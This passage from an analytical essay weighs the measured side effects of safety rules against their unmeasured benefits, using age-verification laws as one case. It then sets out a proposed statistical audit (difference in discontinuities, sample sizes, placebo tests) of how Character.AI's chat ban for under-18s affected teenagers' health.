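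The value of a safeguard against catastrophe depends almost entirely on numbers that these methods can't supply. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, halving a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth $500 million a year. If the risk was only 1 in 100,000, halving it is worth $5 million a year. A study might show that the safeguard costs its users $50 million a year in lost work, which would be well worth paying in the first case and far too much in the second, but it wouldn't show which case is real.

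The study could still narrow the disagreement. On these figures, the safeguard is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly risk by more than $50 million divided by $1 trillion, or 1 in 20,000. People who study how attackers use AI can then argue about whether it does. Some people would object to putting a price on a catastrophe, especially one that could kill everyone. They could still use the study to choose between two safeguards that seem to give equal protection, because the one with smaller side effects is better whatever the catastrophe would cost.

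### Evidence for repeal or for repair

Some people worry that research on side effects mainly helps opponents of regulation, and the age-verification studies partly support that worry. Ford, the chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, found that searches for VPNs rose by about 47 percent in the week of a block and stayed high for about 20 weeks. He concluded that the evidence suggests a "regulatory failure with costs exceeding benefits", though he said it was too early to be sure. *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways*, from the American think tank R Street, treats research on the laws as further evidence that online restrictions are often ineffective and may lead to more dangerous behaviour.

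Ford's conclusion depends much less on his search data than on a separate calculation. He estimates that pornography has about 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If keeping one adult away does as much harm as keeping one minor away does good, a law must deter minors at more than 25 times the rate it deters adults to do more good than harm. But if protecting a minor is worth 25 times as much as an adult's access, the law only has to deter minors at a slightly higher rate than adults. Ford had no data on how many minors or adults the law deterred, and their relative value in the calculation is a moral judgement.

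With AI safeguards too, the danger is that a harmful side effect measured to the nearest percentage point can dominate the debate when nobody can measure the benefit, just as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects any task that brings no bonus.

The same findings that support repealing a rule also show how to improve it. Brown and colleagues found that half of all viewing was on sites that had ignored the age-verification laws, which is as much a reason to enforce the laws against those sites as to repeal them. Florida has since sued XVideos. Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, where the system disclosed to websites only that a visitor was over 18, but left states with more intrusive checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of checking age by how well they work and how much they invade privacy, exclude people or encourage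 censorship, then ranks them by how acceptable they are.

Evidence of a side effect can lead to stricter rules. Ford reports that some American states and the United Kingdom have considered restricting VPNs because children use them to avoid age checks. Such restrictions would create new side effects for people who use VPNs for work or privacy.

The reply is more convincing than the worry, because a harmful side effect exists whether or not anyone measures it, and people who discover that a regulator or a company avoided looking for it will trust its other claims less. But researchers can make their findings harder to misuse by reporting how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the harm. Readers can then see that the harm alone doesn't settle whether the rule is justified.

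## A worked design for auditing an age limit on a companion chatbot

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s had a start date and a sharp age limit, so researchers could compare people just below the limit with people just above it. Nobody appears to have published a study of how the ban affected teenagers' health or behaviour. The audit described here is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are assumptions unless attributed to a source.

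### What the company changed

The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025 and said it would take effect by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that under-18s could at first chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over the following weeks. On the day chat ended, the company launched Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format for teenagers, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. An audit can therefore measure only the effect of replacing chat with Stories, which may be milder than the effect of removing chat without a replacement.

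In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might see and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was also facing several lawsuits, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide. This bad publicity would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, but it probably affected 17- and 18-year-olds about equally.

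Until then, users had only typed in a date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools, warns that they could easily give a false one. The new system, described in an October report by PiunikaWeb (2025), used software to estimate each user's age from login information, activity on the app and data from other companies. Anyone it judged to be under 18 could send a selfie to Persona, a verification company, and then an identity document if the selfie was inconclusive.

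The checks were not ready everywhere by the deadline. A November report by PiunikaWeb (2025) found that they ran only in the United States, were reaching American users gradually, and had classed some adults as minors. The ban seems to have applied more widely, because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also gives 25 November as its start. Outside the United States, the company presumably relied on users' declared ages. Other countries are therefore not an unaffected comparison group, and the audit should use American data.

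### How the ban could help or hurt

The most obvious possible harm is the loss of emotional support. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) studied how young people used Character.AI before the ban. *How do teens use AI companions?*, an article by its researchers in Business Standard, describes their analysis of 2,236 forum posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. Some of these teenagers used "comfort bots" when they were in pain or worried about a test. Others used the characters to write fiction, including one who produced a three-book saga. The article also cites a survey in which only 12 percent of teenagers used AI of any kind for emotional support or advice, so this loss may affect a minority of users.

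The ban could also protect people from the chatbot. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user complained that a character continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. Other users objected that age restrictions removed comfort and creative play along with sexual content. Both complaints could be right, and which matters more may vary from one teenager to another.

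Teenagers could also sleep more. Character.AI's active users average 120 minutes a day on it, according to a court filing by American states described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). If much of teenagers' use was late at night, they could go to bed earlier after losing access, unless they spent the time on another app. Some would move to a different chatbot, which could be safer or more dangerous.

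### Choosing the outcomes in advance

The auditors should publish a short list of primary outcomes before they see any results. The ban began in 2025, and people cannot reliably recall how distressed they were a year ago, so the outcomes must come from records made at the time. Those records should also come from outside Character.AI.

| Primary outcome, over eight weeks | Who records it | Sign of harm |
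|---|---|---|
| Any prescription or emergency visit for anxiety, depression or self-harm | Health insurers | An increase |
| Average sleep per night | The user's phone or watch | A decrease |
| Days on which the user chatted with another companion chatbot | The other chatbot's account history, which the user exports | None by itself |

The first outcome leaves out therapy appointments because an increase in them would be ambiguous. A teenager who loses a chatbot and starts seeing a therapist may be worse off, or may have found better help. An increase in prescriptions would also be ambiguous, though less so, so the auditors should also report emergency visits separately. The third outcome helps explain the other two, since a ban that only moved people to a similar app would probably have little effect on their health.

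No office keeps records of teenagers who stopped writing stories because of the age limit. Interviews could show what that loss meant to some of them, but not how common it was.

### Comparing people just under and just over 18

Regression discontinuity is a method for rules that apply on one side of a cut-off. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months is much like someone aged 18 years and 1 month, but only the younger one came under the ban. In its usual form, the researcher draws one line through the outcomes of people below the cut-off and another through the outcomes of people above it, then measures the jump between the two lines at the cut-off:

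jump = E[Y | age just under 18] − E[Y | age just over 18]

Here Y is the outcome and E is its average. The jump is the effect of the rule if the outcome would otherwise have changed smoothly with age.

Birthdays complicate the comparison because users who lost chat regain it when they turn 18. Someone who turned 18 on 26 November lost it for a single day. A comparison in March would measure the effect of getting chat back, because many people who had just turned 18 by then had lost it in November. The audit should therefore cover only the first weeks of the ban and leave out anyone who turned 18 during them.

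Eight weeks is a good length because other companies began restricting the same age group after that. NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content* reports that on 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages and adding protections for those it judged to be under 18. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that Meta decided around the same time to suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. After 19 January, a difference between 17- and 18-year-olds could be due to any of the three companies' restrictions.

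### Subtracting the gap from a year earlier

Turning 18 changes more than access to a chatbot. Some 18-year-olds have left school. In the United States, 18-year-olds can generally get medical treatment without a parent's consent, and many move from a children's doctor to an adult one. Either change in medical care can affect the number of recorded prescriptions, even if people's health stays the same.

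These things happened in 2024 too, when users on both sides of 18 could still chat. The auditors can measure the gap between the two ages in the same eight weeks a year earlier and subtract it. Economists call this a difference in discontinuities. It needs four groups of people who were already using Character.AI before the end of October in the relevant year:

| Group | Born | Open-ended chat | Prescription or emergency visit (invented) |
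|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18, winter 2025–26 | 20 January to 19 May 2008 | Banned | 12.5% |
| Just over 18, winter 2025–26 | 26 July to 25 November 2007 | Allowed | 10.5% |
| Under 18, winter 2024–25 | 20 January to 19 May 2007 | Allowed | 9.0% |
| Just over 18, winter 2024–25 | 26 July to 25 November 2006 | Allowed | 10.0% |

With these figures, the estimated effect is

(12.5 − 10.5) − (9.0 − 10.0) = 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 percentage points

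An auditor who looked only at the winter of the ban would have reported 2.0 points and missed a third of the effect.

The two groups in each pair differ in average age by about six months, but the gap was the same the year before, so the subtraction also removes the ordinary effect of being slightly older. The main analysis can therefore use plain averages. Adding a linear age trend within each group would be a useful robustness check, though much less precise.

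This depends on the gap staying the same from one year to the next without the ban, but the app's teenage users may have changed. Character.AI's chief executive said the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier safety measures. The teenagers who remained in October 2025 may have been more attached to their characters, or more troubled, than those who used the app a year before. The auditors should match users across the two years on their hours of use in September and October and on their earlier health records. They should define users by their activity before 29 October, because the announcement may have led some people to leave.

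### False ages, late checks and other chatbots

The auditors should assign people to groups by their true date of birth, which health insurers hold, not by the age they gave Character.AI. A 17-year-old who claimed to be 20 and kept chatting still belongs in the under-18 group. Moving him to the adult group would bias the comparison, because teenagers who lie to keep a chatbot are probably more attached to it than those who don't.

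Grouping people by their true age, whether or not they lost chat, dilutes the estimate, as VPNs did for Italy's ChatGPT ban. If 60 percent of the under-18 group lost chat and the software wrongly blocked 5 percent of the 18-year-olds, the share who lost chat differs by only 55 percentage points between the groups. An effect of 5 points from losing chat would then appear as 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 points. Dividing 2.75 by 0.55 recovers the 5 points, provided that the ban affected people only by taking chat away from them. The auditors should report both the smaller figure, which is the effect of the ban as the company enforced it, and the larger one, which is the effect of losing chat.

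Character.AI's records could show how common false ages were. If many people who opened accounts after 29 October entered a date of birth that made them just old enough to count as adults, some of them were probably teenagers. ParentsTogether, a campaign group that supports tighter controls, says the company did not check the age of people who opened new adult accounts. If so, a teenager could have returned within minutes by entering a false date of birth.

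The auditors should exclude the weeks from 29 October to 24 November from both the before and after periods, because the daily allowance was shrinking. The initial two-hour allowance would have restricted only people who used the app more than the average user. The age checks also started gradually, so some teenagers kept chatting after 25 November because the software had not yet reached them, and it may have found the heaviest users first. The auditors should therefore start everyone's eight weeks on 25 November and treat late detection, like a false age, as a reason why fewer people lost access.

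People who moved to another chatbot should stay in the analysis, because moving is one of the ban's effects. If most users found a replacement within a day, an estimate near zero could be correct for this ban, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of a law that closed every companion chatbot to teenagers at once.

### How many people the audit needs

For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

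n = 2 × 7.84 × variance / effect²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For an outcome that 10 percent of people have, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the ban raises that by 5 points among users, then

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.05² ≈ 565

So about 565 people per group would be enough if everyone used the app. Suppose instead that the auditors used the health records of all teenagers without knowing who had the app. If 2 percent of them used it, an effect of 5 points on users would change the average by only 0.1 points. Detecting an effect 50 times smaller takes 50² = 2,500 times as many people, or about 1.4 million per group.

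The 2 percent figure is a reasonable guess. SiliconANGLE reported that the ban would affect about 10 percent of 20 million users, or 2 million people worldwide. If a fifth of them were American, that would be 400,000 people, or about 2 percent of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17.

Subtracting the previous year's gap quadruples the sample the audit needs. It doubles the variance of the estimate, so each group must be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two.

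| People studied | Effect to detect | Per group, one winter | Per group, both winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, all of whom the ban affects as intended | 5 points | 565 | 1,130 |
| Known users, with a 55-point difference in access | 2.75 points | 1,870 | 3,730 |
| Known users | 2 points | 3,530 | 7,060 |
| All teenagers, 2 percent of them users | 0.1 points | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |

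Only about 1.3 million Americans are born in any four months, so the last version is impossible even with a health record for everyone in the country. Wider age bands would include more people, but those people would be less alike. Correcting for testing three primary outcomes would raise all the numbers by about a third.

The most serious harms are the hardest to detect because they are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 goes to an emergency room for self-harm in an ordinary eight-week period. To detect a 50% increase caused by the ban, the audit would need about 125,000 known users in each of the four groups. An audit of a few thousand people could easily miss an increase of that size.

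### Finding the users before the records disappear

There were probably enough users for an audit. The states' filing lists more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered with an age under 18, though some people have several accounts and others have stopped using theirs. But only Character.AI can identify the users, and it is in bankruptcy.

The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named a buyer for the app and said it expected to complete the sale around 31 December, if a court approved it. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The company did not specify what would happen to those records, or whether someone who had registered at 17 and since turned 18 would count as a minor.

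The states object to the sale because users told the chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Auditors need each user's date of birth, days of use before the announcement, and the date chat ended, but they don't need to read the conversations. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, the company also gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Scores from before the announcement would let the auditors report separately on people who were already in trouble.

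A university or public health agency could hold this short list under court supervision and ask users for permission to link it to their health records. Everyone in the proposed groups is now an adult and can give permission without a parent.

If the list is lost, the auditors could advertise for former users and ask them to share their own data, since Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* reports that users can export it. This study would be much weaker because people who were badly hurt by losing a character may be especially keen to take part, and those who lost interest in the app may never see the advertisement.

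### Placebo tests

The auditors should list their placebo tests along with the primary outcomes, and use groups about as large as those in the main comparison.

- **Other ages.** Repeat the whole calculation at 19, where people on both sides could still chat, and at 17, where people on both sides lost it.
- **Earlier dates.** Compare the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 as if the ban had begun a year early. Going back several more years would show how much the gap at 18 normally varies, which a single earlier winter can't.
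- **Another outcome.** Test prescriptions for acne. A move to an adult doctor could change these, but losing a chatbot for eight weeks should not.
- **Non-users.** Repeat the main comparison among people of the same ages who never had a Character.AI account.

The comparison with non-users is probably the most useful. If prescriptions also rose among 17-year-olds who had never used the app, something else must have affected that age group, such as a change in insurance rules. The auditors could subtract that rise from the rise among users, as in a triple difference.

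### Reading the result

Suppose the auditors decide in advance that an effect of less than 2 points on prescriptions and emergency visits is too small to matter. If they recruit 7,060 users per group, the 95 percent range will extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate.

An estimate of +3.0 points, with a range from +1.6 to +4.4, would be good evidence of harm if the placebo results were close to zero. It would justify changes such as a longer phase-in or an offer of human support when chat ends. It would not by itself justify lifting the ban, because the audit covers only people close to 18 and the ban was also meant to protect much younger children. One lawsuit involves a child of 11, and another a boy who died at 14. A study of younger teenagers would need a different comparison, perhaps between heavy and light users of the same age.

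An estimate of −3.0 would suggest that the ban improved users' health, but the auditors should first check that it did not merely stop people from seeking treatment. A fall in prescriptions is stronger evidence of better health if emergency visits did not rise and users slept longer. If users slept longer but also needed more treatment, the auditors should report the two results separately, because any weighting used to combine them into one score would be a moral judgement.

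An estimate of +1.0 would have a range of −0.4 to +2.4. That result would be inconclusive because the range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter, so the auditors should collect more data or say that the question is still open. An estimate of +0.2 would be more informative because its whole range, −1.2 to +1.6, is within the 2-point limit. The auditors could then say that the ban had no important effect on this outcome among older teenagers in its first eight weeks.

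They could say much less about the following year, because people in the under-18 group began turning 18 on 20 January and the other companies expanded their restrictions. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports another change for young users in August. This audit would not detect whether losing a companion at 17 makes someone lonelier at 20 or leads them to make closer friends.
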